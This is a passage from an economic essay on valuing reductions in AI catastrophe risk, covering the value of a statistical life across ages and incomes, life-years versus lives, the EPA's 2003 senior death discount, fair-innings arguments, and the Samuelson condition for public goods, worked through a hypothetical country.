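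Shepard and Zeckhauser (1984), in *Survival versus Consumption*, built a full model of these two cases. In the "Robinson Crusoe" case, people must live entirely on their own earnings and savings. In the other, they can borrow against future earnings and buy fair annuities, which pay an income for life. *Life-Cycle Consumption and Willingness to Pay for Increased Survival*, a working paper on the same model, gives results for American men at 1978 incomes. In the Crusoe case, the value rises from $500,000 at age 20 to $1.25 million at 40, then falls to $630,000 at 60. In the other case, it is highest at 20, at $1.26 million, and falls to $830,000 by 60. Real people are somewhere in between, since a 20-year-old can get a student loan but can't borrow against a whole career.

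High enough interest rates can also make the dollar value of life rise with age, even as its value in welfare falls. *The Older the More Valuable* points out that a dollar is worth more to the young because it has longer to earn interest.

If a person has no use for money after death, a high risk of dying gives them less reason to save it, so their VSL rises. In the formula, when *v* and *v*′ are zero, the VSL is about 11% higher at a 90% chance of survival than at near-certain survival, and twice as high at a 50% chance. This could partly offset the effect of having fewer years left. But the increase is smaller for people who want to leave money to their children, and Andersson and Treich note that it disappears if people can buy fair annuities.

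Health also affects how much people would pay for safety. In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) show that an improvement in health is worth more to people who have higher lifetime incomes and are already healthier. They also find that one improvement raises the value of the next, since a longer life is more worth protecting. If AI brought the medical advances Bostrom hopes for, people would therefore have reason to pay more to prevent a later AI catastrophe.

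### What the studies find about age

Theory allows almost any relationship between age and VSL, so the question is empirical. Aldy and Viscusi found that VSL rises and then falls over working life. Several earlier wage studies had assumed that VSL changes in a straight line with age, and some of them implied that it turns negative somewhere between 42 and 60, meaning that workers past that age would pay to be in more danger.

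Aldy and Viscusi avoided this by running a separate regression for each age from 18 to 62 in each of eight years, 360 in all, and then fitting a curve to the results. They also fitted a second curve that allows for year of birth, because a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old in the same year differ in generation as well as age, and the younger one can expect a higher lifetime income.

| | Comparing people of different ages | Allowing for year of birth |
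|---|---|---|
| Age 18 | $4.87 million | $3.39 million |
| Peak | $8.27 million at 39 | $7.79 million at 46 |
| Age 62 | $1.67 million | $5.09 million |

The first curve is right for adding up what today's population would pay, because it compares people as they are, including differences in wealth between generations. The second is better for predicting how a person's willingness to pay will change with age. Much of the drop in the first curve reflects the older workers' lower lifetime incomes, and whether that should lower the value placed on their safety is a question of how to correct for income.

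The inverted U also conflicts with a constant value per life-year. Aldy and Viscusi spread each VSL over a worker's remaining years of life, adjusting for year of birth and discounting at 3%. The value of a year peaked at $401,000 at age 54 and was still about $350,000 at 62, higher than for any worker under 40.

Wage studies disagree about older workers. Aldy and Viscusi cite one that found the VSL rising with age among workers aged 51 to 65, and another that found it roughly flat. They attribute part of the disagreement to data on deaths. Older workers face a higher risk of death in almost every industry, so a study that assigns them the industry average understates the risk they are paid to accept and inflates their VSL.

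The surveys suggest a smaller decline in willingness to pay in old age. In Ontario, Alberini and colleagues found that it was about 30% lower after 70 than at younger ages. They found no statistically significant decline in the United States. People with cancer or chronic heart or lung disease were willing to pay at least as much as healthier people. In a working paper on the surveys, Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues concluded that there was little or no evidence for adjusting the VSL for age or health.

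That conclusion may be too strong for age. A survey of 1,200 people over 40 could easily miss a moderate fall in willingness to pay among the oldest. The Ontario respondents also had to travel to an office in the city centre, which kept out the frailest, and only 26% of eligible households took part. A later survey, *Demand for health risk reductions*, found markedly different age patterns in Canada and the United States, so the contrast between the two countries may be real.

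The evidence for the inverted U is therefore strongest between ages 18 and 62, and the evidence on people over 70 suggests that values fall modestly or not at all. The wage data stop before retirement and the surveys start at 40, so neither compares a 25-year-old directly with a 75-year-old. An analyst who wants values for both ages has to combine the two methods, which can give very different estimates.

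Neither method covers children, who have no wages and can't sensibly answer questions about money and death. Analysts have to rely on what parents would pay to protect their children, which reflects the parents' concern and budget. The example country has only adults, but a real valuation would have to include these amounts without counting them again as part of the parents' concern for others.

### How the value rises with income

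Richer people would pay more for the same protection because they usually have a more comfortable life to lose and because giving up a dollar reduces their welfare less. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The value of a statistical life*, reviewed more than 60 wage studies from ten countries and estimated this elasticity at about 0.5 to 0.6.

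At that elasticity, doubling a person's income raises their VSL by 41 to 52%. A banker would need to earn 15 to 25 times as much as a cleaner to be willing to pay five times as much for the same cut in risk.

This estimate conflicts with Jones's model of AI risk. With gamma at 2, doubling yearly consumption from $20,000 to $40,000 raises the model's value of a year of life almost fivefold, from $50,000 to $240,000. Andersson and Treich note that strongly curved utility usually implies a high income elasticity, so the conflict comes from the gamma assumption and would arise in similar models.

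In Jones's model, the rich refuse AI's risks sooner than the poor because their lives are worth a larger multiple of their consumption. If the elasticity is below 1, that multiple falls as people get richer, and the poor should refuse sooner. The wage studies don't refute Jones, because differences in pay between workers are an imperfect guide to how one society's preferences would change as it grew richer. But his result about rich and poor depends on the multiple rising as people get richer, which the studies did not find.

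Applying the same elasticity to much poorer countries also gives odd results. If the VSL is $10 million at an income of $60,000 and the elasticity is 0.55, the VSL at an income of $6,000 is about $2.8 million. The poorer person would then pay about $2,800 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 1,000, which is nearly half of their annual income, while the richer person would pay a sixth of theirs. With an elasticity of 1, both would pay a sixth. People who struggle to buy food seem unlikely to give up a larger share of their income for safety than richer people do, so an elasticity close to 1 is more plausible for comparisons between rich and poor countries.

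### From ordinary risks to an AI catastrophe

The safety programme's effect is within the usual range for a VSL. Alberini and colleagues say that wage studies typically value risk changes of around 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. A VSL is harder to apply to proposals that would remove or create a much larger risk.

Consider a person with $2 million, counting future earnings, who has no use for money after death. With gamma at 0.8, their VSL for small risks is $10 million. To remove a risk *r* completely, they would pay the amount *C* that makes certain survival with less money as good as the original gamble:

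($2 million − *C*)^0.2 = (1 − *r*) × ($2 million)^0.2.

Raising both sides to the fifth power gives *C* = $2 million × [1 − (1 − *r*)^5]. A similar calculation gives the payment they would demand to accept the same risk if they were otherwise safe.

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Would pay to remove it | Would demand to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,980 | $10,030 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $98,000 | $103,000 |
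| 10% | $1 million | $819,000 | $1.39 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.94 million | $62 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $2 million | no amount is enough |

For a risk of 1 in 1,000, the VSL is accurate to within 1%. At 50% it is useless, because people's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid the risk but not the payment they would need to accept it. Even at 10%, the payment needed to accept the risk is 70% higher than the amount people would pay to avoid it. An analyst who values a dangerous AI launch therefore has to ask whether people are paying to avoid a risk they already face or being paid to accept a new one. The person in the table can also spend all their future earnings at once, and someone who can't borrow would reach the limit on what they can pay much sooner.

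Human extinction caused by AI also differs from a fatal workplace accident because it leaves no one to inherit a person's savings. If leaving an inheritance gives a person a tenth of the welfare of being alive, they lose 90% of that welfare in an ordinary death and all of it in extinction, which is 11% more. So even someone thinking only about their own life and estate might pay somewhat more to prevent extinction than to prevent an equally likely fatal accident.

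The bigger uncertainty is whether people's attitude to familiar dangers carries over to AI. A roofer can change jobs and knows people who have fallen, whereas nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe or could avoid one by moving. These differences could raise or lower willingness to pay, and wage data cannot show which.

Researchers could ask about AI directly by adapting the survey of Alberini and colleagues to a fall in risk from 2.0% to 1.9%. But respondents would have to accept those figures, and someone who thinks the true risk is zero, or 50%, would be answering a different question. They would also have to consider only their own safety, which is difficult when the scenario kills their families too. Researchers could check the answers by offering some respondents a cut of 1 in 1,000 and others a cut of 5 in 1,000. If both groups would pay similar amounts, their answers would show support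 for AI safety in general but could not be used to calculate a VSL.

### When the probabilities are tiny

A single audit or security rule might reduce the risk by far less than 1 in 1,000, and people are especially inconsistent about very small probabilities. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) discusses how the judge Richard Posner valued such a risk. Some people feared that a particle collider on Long Island might destroy the Earth, and Posner put the chance at 1 in 10 million a year. Wage studies suggested a value of about $5 million a life, but Posner used $50,000. He reasoned that people demand disproportionately large payments to accept large risks, and so probably demand disproportionately small ones for tiny risks. He multiplied by 6 billion people, doubled the result to allow for future lives, and got $600 trillion as the cost of extinction.

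Johnson objects that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was, and that ignoring tiny risks is irrational. At $5 million a life, the deaths of everyone then alive would cost $30 quadrillion, even without counting future lives. The first part of his objection is too strong, since the table shows that the price per unit of risk can reasonably change when the risk is large. But the table doesn't support Posner either, because the price per unit levels off at $10 million as the risk shrinks.

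A lower rate for tiny risks would also make the value of a cut in risk depend on how a government divides it into steps. Suppose the rate is $50,000 for any cut below one in a million and $5 million for larger cuts. A cut of two in a million is then worth $10 a person. If the government makes the same cut in four equal steps, each step is worth 2.5 cents a person, and all four together are worth 10 cents.

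Johnson shows that Posner's conclusion is also sensitive to his assumptions. Posner's figures gave the collider a net loss of $100 million. Johnson lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, raised the guessed benefit of the research from $250 million a year to $350 million, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

People can also put far too much weight on tiny risks. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) discusses a 1998 experiment in which the researcher Olivier Chanel asked people to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and offered them an imaginary $220,000 to swallow one. At a VSL of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth one cent, yet about half refused. Dividing the payment by the risk implies that they valued their lives at more than $220 trillion each, over four billion times Posner's figure. Some said they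 would refuse no matter how many pills there were.

Blasco and Chichilnisky argue that expected-utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability, cannot explain why someone would refuse the pill no matter how small the risk of death. They propose adding a fixed weight for the worst outcome, however unlikely. A simpler explanation is that the subjects distrusted the offer or disliked risking their lives for cash. No real money was at stake, and people who refuse the pill probably take larger risks whenever they cross a busy road.

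Even if the proposed theory is right, it doesn't support paying more for the safety programme. In the theory's example, a person who refuses a gamble at any odds puts at least 7% of the weight on the worst outcome, whatever its probability. A programme that lowers the risk from 2.0% to 1.9% leaves that outcome possible, so this fixed weight doesn't change. Only the remaining weight, at most 93%, responds to the reduction, so the person would value it slightly less than someone with ordinary preferences would. The person would pay a great deal only for a programme that eliminated the risk.

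### The two measures with values that vary by age

The example country's assumed VSL is $9 million at age 25, $12 million at 50 and $6 million at 75. These illustrative figures follow the inverted U, but they fall more steeply after 50 than either survey found.

| Age | Safety programme, per person | Safety programme, total | Slower deployment, per person | Slower deployment, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
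| 25 | $9,000 | $360 billion | $9,000 | $360 billion |
| 50 | $12,000 | $480 billion | $6,000 | $240 billion |
| 75 | $6,000 | $120 billion | −$24,000 | −$480 billion |
| All | | $960 billion | | $120 billion |

The safety programme is now worth $960 billion, $90 billion less than it costs. It also fell short at the uniform VSL, by $50 billion. If the income elasticity of the VSL is 0.5 to 0.6, everyone's income would have to be 16 to 20% higher for the programme to be worth its present cost.

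If every life is valued at $10 million, slower deployment loses $200 billion, because it causes 20,000 more deaths than it prevents. If the value varies by age, it gains $120 billion, although the deaths are the same. The change comes entirely from giving less weight to the 75-year-olds, who bear the loss.

The oldest group's VSL is also the least certain of the three. The next table changes only that value.

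| VSL at 75 | Safety programme, after its cost | Slower deployment |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million, half the value at 50 | −$90 billion | +$120 billion |
| $8.4 million, 30% lower than at 50 | −$42 billion | −$72 billion |
| $12 million, the same as at 50 | +$30 billion | −$360 billion |

Slower deployment passes only if the VSL at age 75 is below $7.5 million, and the safety programme passes only if it is above $10.5 million. If the VSL falls with age by 30%, as in the Ontario survey, neither measure passes. If it doesn't fall at all, which the American survey could not rule out, the safety programme passes and slower deployment fails badly.

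## Choosing between lives, life-years and age weights

A VSL that falls with age weights an older person's death by how much older people would pay to avoid it. That is a strange basis for public policy, since the amount depends partly on their savings. An analyst can instead count every life equally, count the years of life at stake, or openly choose a weight for each age.

### Four ways to count

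The simplest method uses one VSL for everybody. It assumes that a death at 75 is as bad as a death at 25, so the number of years lost makes no difference.

Valuing each age group's safety by its own willingness to pay assumes that people are the best judges of what their safety is worth to them. But willingness to pay also reflects limits on their spending, such as a student's inability to borrow.

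The third method puts the same value on a year of life at any age. Saving a 25-year-old with 55 years left counts 4.6 times as much as saving a 75-year-old with 12. This assumes years are interchangeable between people, so one extra year for each of 55 people is as good as 55 years for one person. The method also gives less weight to saving men, poor people and the chronically ill, because they have shorter life expectancies.

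Explicit age weights are numbers that an analyst, a government or the public chooses for each age. Using them assumes that age matters for some reason other than money or years left to live, usually fairness. The weights can vary with age in any pattern, so someone has to defend the pattern chosen.

The table applies all four to the example country. The last row uses the 37% reduction for people over 70 that the US government once applied.

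| Method | Safety programme (costs $1,050 billion) | Slower deployment |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million per life | $1,000 billion | −$200 billion |
| VSL of $9 million, $12 million and $6 million by age | $960 billion | +$120 billion |
| $333,333 per life-year | $1,213 billion | +$613 billion |
| $10 million per life, 37% less over 70 | $926 billion | +$96 billion |

Slower deployment leads to a net loss of 20,000 lives but a net gain of 1.84 million life-years. The 25-year-olds gain 2.2 million life-years and the 50-year-olds gain 600,000, while the 75-year-olds lose 960,000. No value per life or per life-year can reconcile the two results, because one count is negative and the other is positive.

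The safety programme, by contrast, passes only if each of the 3.64 million life-years it saves is worth more than about $288,000. It passes at $333,333, which is $10 million divided by the 30 years that a 50-year-old has left. If the analyst instead divided by the population's average of 36.4 years, a life-year would be worth about $275,000 and the programme would fail, because its value would be $1.0 trillion, exactly as before. The result therefore depends on the price per life-year, and an analyst who reports only that "life-years favour the programme" hides the choice of that price.

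Discounting later years of life at 3% narrows the gap between young and old. If the analyst does this and resets the price so that a 50-year-old's remaining life is still worth $10 million, the safety programme is worth $1.048 trillion, which is $2 billion less than it costs. Slower deployment still passes, but its gain falls to $340 billion.

The life-year result for slower deployment also depends on survivors living only as long as people do now. If AI medicine added the same number of years to every survivor's life, the life-years lost to the 20,000 extra deaths would grow with that number, and above 92 added years, slower deployment would lose life-years as well as lives. Someone who expects the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model therefore cannot use today's life expectancies to argue that delay saves life-years.

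### The "senior death discount"

The 37% reduction comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used it to value Clear Skies, a plan President George W. Bush announced in 2002 to cut three pollutants from power plants by roughly 70%. The EPA published two estimates of the plan's benefits. One valued every life at $6.1 million, according to the Federalist Society. The alternative used $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for people over 70, according to the Center for Effective Government's *EPA Blasted for 'Senior Death Discount'* (2003). The White House budget office had pushed for the lower figure.

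The EPA took the size of the reduction from a 1982 British road-safety survey, in which the economist Michael Jones-Lee and his colleagues found that the VSL of a 70-year-old was about 63% of that of a 40-year-old. The EPA therefore applied what British respondents said they would pay for safer roads to elderly Americans exposed to air pollution.

The two estimates for 2020 were $93 billion and $11 billion a year. The age discount, which critics blamed, could not have caused most of the difference. Even if everyone the plan saved had been over 70, a 37% discount would have lowered the $93 billion only to $59 billion. The alternative estimate also started from a lower VSL, converted lives into life-years, and assumed that long-term exposure to fine particles causes no deaths. The EPA explained that this last assumption alone cut the estimated number of deaths avoided by about 40%.

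The discount drew protests in the spring of 2003. The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* describes a small demonstration in Los Angeles where people wore stickers advertising a 37% senior discount. Older people and health advocates also criticized the practice at a series of public meetings. On May 7 the EPA's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that the agency would stop using the discount, according to a critic's statement in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*.

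Whitman's announcement did not end the use of life-years. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that the EPA would still make the calculations the White House wanted, though she said they would not influence her decisions. John Graham, who was in charge of reviewing regulations at the White House, pointed out that agencies had been allowed to use life expectancy since 1996 and that the Food and Drug Administration did so routinely. Environmentalists replied that this method values older people's lives less even without a separate discount.

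In EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2003), published four months after the withdrawal, the main estimate for 2020 works out to about $7.1 million per death avoided. The alternative estimate, which still adjusted for the life expectancy of the people at risk, works out to $1.9 million. Clear Skies had benefits greater than its costs under both estimates, so the argument about age did not affect whether the plan was worthwhile.

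The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten defended the discount with a story about a fire chief who can rescue either a town's seniors or its toddlers. Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* answers that a real fire chief would have enough pumps for both. That reply works for cleaner air, which helps young and old together, but not for slower deployment, which saves 60,000 younger people but loses 80,000 older ones.

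### Official practice in 2026

US federal guidance still reflects the 2003 dispute. Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued that September, tells agencies not to adjust a VSL for age. It also encourages them to report results in both lives and life-years, and allows a higher value per life-year for older people, who may have more savings to spend on safety. The EPA still cited the 2003 circular in January 2026.

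In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the lives that cleaner air saves. The agency says its past figures gave the public "a false sense of precision" about fine particles and ozone. It lists uncertainty about how pollution affects health, how to value deaths and how to discount the future. Until it is confident in its models, it will report tons of pollution and leave the health benefits out of the monetary total.

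Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the EPA has published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, with the approval of several scientific review panels. They also point out that costs are uncertain, yet the turbine analysis gives dollar figures for them and spends only a few lines on their uncertainty. This second point is hard to answer. Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to report a range, and leaving the benefit out of the total amounts to setting it to zero. Viscusi, whose wage studies helped establish the VSL, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" (Carrier Management, 2026).

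The practice has since spread to other rules. An opinion article, Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), says that the agency no longer even estimates the number of lives saved, although its head, Lee Zeldin, promised in January to keep considering them. In September the EPA repealed carbon limits on power plants and claimed $370 million in savings for business. It gave no figure for the cost to public health, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Revokes Limits on Power Plants' Climate Pollution* (2026). The previous administration had estimated that the limits would prevent 1,200 deaths in 2035 alone. At $10 million per death, preventing them would be worth $12 billion.

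The EPA's new approach applies to air pollution, and nobody has extended it to AI. Applied to the safety programme, it would count no benefits against the $1.05 trillion cost, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is much less certain than the death rate from fine particles.

The UK counts lives for some purposes and life-years for others. Road safety appraisals use a single value for preventing a death, around £2 million, whatever the person's age. For health effects, the 2022 edition of the Treasury's *Green Book*, the government's guide to appraising spending, uses £70,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year in full health. The result for a safety measure could therefore depend on which department appraised it. Slower deployment would fail if appraised by lives, as a new road is, but pass if appraised by life-years, as a new drug is.

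The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides which treatments England's health service should fund, gives a QALY the same basic value at every age. Since 2022 it has multiplied that value by 1.2 or 1.7 for severe diseases, judging severity by the number or share of healthy years a patient stands to lose. The rule has no explicit age preference, but a 25-year-old can qualify for the higher multiplier by standing to lose 18 healthy years, while a 75-year-old with 12 years left can qualify only by the share lost.

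### Which ages people would save

Surveys can also measure population preferences, by asking people which lives a public programme should save.

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 American households. Respondents chose between a programme that would save younger people and one that would save a larger number of older people, and the researchers varied the numbers. For the median respondent, saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving seven 60-year-olds. A 20-year-old has roughly three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, so respondents favoured the young more than counting life-years would.

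Johannesson and Johansson (1997), in *Is the Valuation of a QALY Gained Independent of Age?*, found an even steeper decline in Sweden. In their telephone survey of about 1,000 people, saving one 30-year-old was equivalent to saving five people aged 50 or about 35 people aged 70. If the Swedish ratio for 70-year-olds also held at 75, the 80,000 older people who die because of slower deployment would count for no more than about 2,300 people aged 30.

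A much larger study also found a preference for sparing the young, but it doesn't give a comparable ratio. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues collected nearly 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers on a website, so they don't represent their countries, and choosing between two cartoon figures is very different from making a budget decision.

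These judgements differ greatly from what people would pay to reduce their own risk. In the Ontario survey, willingness to pay was 30% lower after age 70, which makes one younger person worth about 1.4 older ones. The Swedish ratio is about 25 times as large. Cropper worked on both the Ontario survey and the American survey of life-saving programmes, so the difference is unlikely to come from separate research groups having different sympathies.

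Part of the explanation is that tight budgets limit what young people would pay, and a question about a public programme removes that limit. Respondents may also think it fair to give priority to people who have lived fewer years, a concern that doesn't usually arise when someone buys a smoke alarm.

The surveys are good evidence that the public would give priority to the young, but poor evidence for any particular weight. People often find it hard to say whether five or 35 is the right number, and respondents who think that no number of 70-year-olds could outweigh one 30-year-old push the median up. The ratios also don't determine a total, which depends on the age used as the baseline. The safety programme fails badly if a 30-year-old's life is set at $10 million and everyone else's is marked down, but passes easily if a 50-year-old's is set at $10 million and younger people's are marked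 up.

### Fair innings and age discrimination

The best-known argument for putting the young first is that everyone deserves a fair innings, a normal span of perhaps 70 years. The philosopher John Harris discussed it in *The Value of Life* (1985). On this view, if only one of a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old can live, it should be the 30-year-old, because the 75-year-old has already had the full span. But in this version everyone below the threshold has an equal claim, so it gives no reason to prefer a 25-year-old to a 50-year-old.

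Harris also saw the case against it. Everyone who wants to go on living loses the same thing by dying, the rest of their life, and may value it as much at 75 as at 25. He later became a firm critic of using age to ration health care.

The health economist Alan Williams extended the idea in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997). He measured the innings in quality-adjusted years and proposed giving more weight to people who were likely to fall further short of it. Poor people tend to die younger and spend more of their lives ill, so they would get more weight than rich people of the same age.

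The obvious objection is that this is age discrimination. A government that valued people's lives less because of their race or sex would cause outrage, and the seniors who protested in 2003 saw no difference when the reason was age. The philosopher Norman Daniels replies that people never change race, but everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A health service that always favours the young can therefore treat everyone equally over a whole lifetime.

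Daniels's reply works better for a permanent health service than for a single decision about AI. The 75-year-olds in the example country would lose their lives under a policy that favours the young, without having benefited from such a policy when they were 25. Supporters of age weights can still say that the 75-year-olds have already had 75 years of life. This is the fair innings argument, which does not depend on equal treatment in the past.

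The charge of discrimination matters much less for the safety programme than for slower deployment. The programme gives a 75-year-old exactly the same protection as a 25-year-old, and age weights affect only the estimate of its total value, whereas their use in decisions about slowing deployment influences who dies.

### Who counts as worse off

Bostrom uses prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Applying this view to age means deciding whether the old or the young are worse off. Bostrom considers four ways to decide, and the best date for superintelligence moves earlier or later depending on which is used.

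| What makes someone worse off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer years left | The old | Earlier |
| Fewer years lived so far | The young | Later |
| A shorter total lifespan | Older people in rich countries, on Bostrom's forecast | Earlier |
| Not reaching about 70 | People who may die before then | Much later |

Bostrom uses an example to reject the view that people have a stronger claim if they have lived for less time so far. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to favor the 10-year-old, because both face the same length of life and would gain the same 20 years. Bostrom thinks total lifespan explains this better, since it gives them equal claims.

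However, total lifespan does not clearly favour the old. Bostrom's conclusion about rich countries assumes that recent medical progress will continue, so that today's children will live longer than people now around 80. In the example country, the 25-year-olds and 50-year-olds can expect to live to 80. The 75-year-olds can expect to live to 87, because they have already survived the dangers that kill some people earlier. On these figures, the 75-year-olds are the best off, so the same reading favours a later launch. Bostrom says the direction is unclear in poor countries, where many children die young.

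He also warns that there are two separate reasons to favour someone with a short life. An extra year may benefit them more, just as an extra $100 benefits a poor person more, and they may also have a stronger claim to a benefit of the same size. An analyst who assigns diminishing value to extra life-years has already counted the first reason. Adding a priority weight is then legitimate only if it represents the second, and it is easy to count the first twice.

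### Whether a life is full at seventy

Bostrom calls the fourth reading the "full cup" view. It treats a person as a cup that life has filled by about age 70, after which more years add little. This view would favor a later launch for several reasons. Very long lives would lose most of their value, so success would be worth less. The young would have more to lose from a catastrophe, because it could stop them reaching 70, while the old would have little at stake either way. The young would also get more weight because they have not reached 70 yet.

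His main objection is that the view confuses age with the problems that usually come with it. Many people over 70 are ill, lonely or losing their independence, and this is why extra years can seem worth less. If superintelligence restored their health and kept their friends alive, it would be hard to see why their age alone should make an extra year worth less.

He adds that older people value their remaining time highly even in present conditions. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. Those still alive a year later would give up even less. The people who made decisions for the patients underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time. This last finding is also a reason to be cautious about the surveys on saving people of different ages, since people judging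 from outside may not know how much an older person has to lose.

The objection succeeds against the full cup view as Bostrom states it. If only years before 70 count, slower deployment in the example country saves 2.2 million years and loses none, because the deaths of 80,000 people aged 75 count for nothing. Hardly anyone who gives priority to the young holds a view that extreme.

Evidence that older people enjoy their lives or want to go on living doesn't refute the fair innings argument, which Bostrom distinguishes from the full cup view in a footnote. That argument is about fairness. Someone can accept that a healthy year at 80 is as good as a healthy year at 30 and still think that a person of 30 should have the chance to reach 80 first.

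A better reply, in Bostrom's footnote, is that a fair innings would presumably be longer if living to 500 became normal. By that standard, a 75-year-old has had 15% of a fair share and a 25-year-old 5%, so both have had far less than they should. But such lifespans would become normal only after a successful launch, and when people are deciding when to launch, only the 75-year-old has had a normal lifespan.

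Under the fair innings argument, a moderate weight is also enough to change the result. If the 25-year-olds and 50-year-olds count equally, as in the version Harris discussed, slower deployment passes whenever a 75-year-old's life counts for less than three-quarters of theirs.

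## Adding up individual values for a protection everyone shares

Age weights are judgements about fairness. The standard economic test avoids them by adding up what people would pay for their own safety. The sum is simple to calculate, but it doesn't determine who pays, or how much protection to buy when nobody knows how much protection a dollar of safety work provides.

### The Samuelson condition

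Everyone gets the same amount of protection from a shared catastrophe, though some would pay more for it than others. They can't each choose how much to buy at a common price, as they can with bread. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out that a society should expand such a public good until the sum of everyone's marginal willingness to pay equals the marginal cost, a rule known as the Samuelson condition.

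If a further small cut in risk costs less than the combined amount people would pay for it, the government should buy it, because it could charge everyone slightly less than their maximum, cover the cost and leave everyone better off. If the last cut cost more than the combined amount people would pay for it, the government has bought too much, because it could cancel that cut and use the savings to more than compensate everyone. Neither improvement is possible when the cost of the last cut equals the combined amount people would pay for it.

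For a cut in the risk of death, a person's marginal willingness to pay per unit of risk is their VSL. If *r* is the size of the cut and *C*(*r*) its cost, the condition for *n* people is

VSL₁ + VSL₂ + … + VSLₙ = *C*′(*r*),

where *C*′(*r*) is the cost per unit of a little more protection. With VSLs of $9 million at 25, $12 million at 50 and $6 million at 75, the left side for the example country comes to $960 billion for each 1 in 1,000.

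Because the condition concerns the last bit of protection, a programme that fails as a whole may still be worth buying in part. Suppose each half of the safety programme's risk reduction is worth $480 billion, but the easier half costs $400 billion and the harder half $650 billion. The whole programme is worth $90 billion less than it costs, while the easier half is worth $80 billion more than it costs, so the country should buy only the easier half.

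### Why markets and single countries buy too little

Suppose the programme cost only $105 billion, a tenth of its actual price. Each dollar would then buy the country about $9 worth of safety. But a 25-year-old who gave a dollar would personally get less than a ten-millionth of a dollar's worth, and would enjoy any protection other people paid for anyway. The selfish choice is to pay nothing, which economists call free-riding. If everyone free-rides, the country gets no protection, even though everyone would be better off if they all paid.

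People free-ride on others' political effort as well as on their money. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that anyone who campaigns for a safer world bears a large part of the burden and gets a small part of the benefit, and that politicians and regulators have little incentive to act either.

AI companies have a related problem, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Take a company with 5,000 employees in the example country. If its new system raised everyone's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, the loss at a VSL of $10 million would be $1 trillion, of which its own staff would bear $50 million. The company could profit from a launch that cost the country far more than the company gained. The threat of lawsuits usually makes companies more careful, but nobody would be alive to sue after human extinction.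 Competition makes the problem worse, since the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to launch, as Shulman and Thornley note.

Countries also free-ride on one another. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses forecasts from a 2022 tournament, in which people with good forecasting records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%. Removing one hundredth of that risk would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States and, if every life were valued at $7 million, $216.9 billion to the world. A measure that cost $50 billion would therefore be worth more than its cost to the world, but less than its cost to the United States if it paid alone. The world figure overstates what people would pay in total, because people in poorer countries would pay less, but the total would still be much larger than the United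 States figure.

Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could agree to split the cost of measures that are too expensive for any one of them. Such an agreement is harder to reach when the countries are also competitors. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare the AI race to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Everyone might prefer a slower race, but no one can credibly promise to slow down. They add that even if the United States solved this problem at home, the effort would fail without China and others.

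### The summed test, a vote and unanimous consent

A measure can pass the summed test and still leave many people worse off, but the safety programme would fail the test if the government charged everyone $10,500 for it. The 25-year-olds would lose $1,500 each, the 50-year-olds would gain $1,500 and the 75-year-olds would lose $4,500. The gains would total $60 billion and the losses $150 billion. Most people would also vote against the programme if they considered only their own safety and money, since 60 million of the 100 million would lose.

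At lower prices the tests disagree.

| Charge per person | Total value minus cost | Share who gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10,500 | −$90 billion | 40% |
| $9,500 | +$10 billion | 40% |
| $8,500 | +$110 billion | 80% |
| $5,500 | +$410 billion | 100% |

At a charge of $9,500, the programme is worth more than it costs but would still lose a vote. At $8,500 it would also win the vote, though not unanimously, because the 75-year-olds would still pay more than the protection is worth to them. Everyone gains only if the charge is below $6,000.

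A measure can also win the vote and fail the summed test, because a vote ignores how much each person gains or loses. At a uniform VSL of $10 million, slower deployment is worth $10,000 to each 25-year-old and $5,000 to each 50-year-old, so 80% of the country would vote for it. But each 75-year-old loses $40,000, which makes the total a loss of $200 billion.

Economists often defend the summed test by saying that the winners could compensate the losers, but governments rarely pay such compensation. Compensation would be especially difficult with slower deployment, because many of the losers would be dead.

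### Charging people what protection is worth to them

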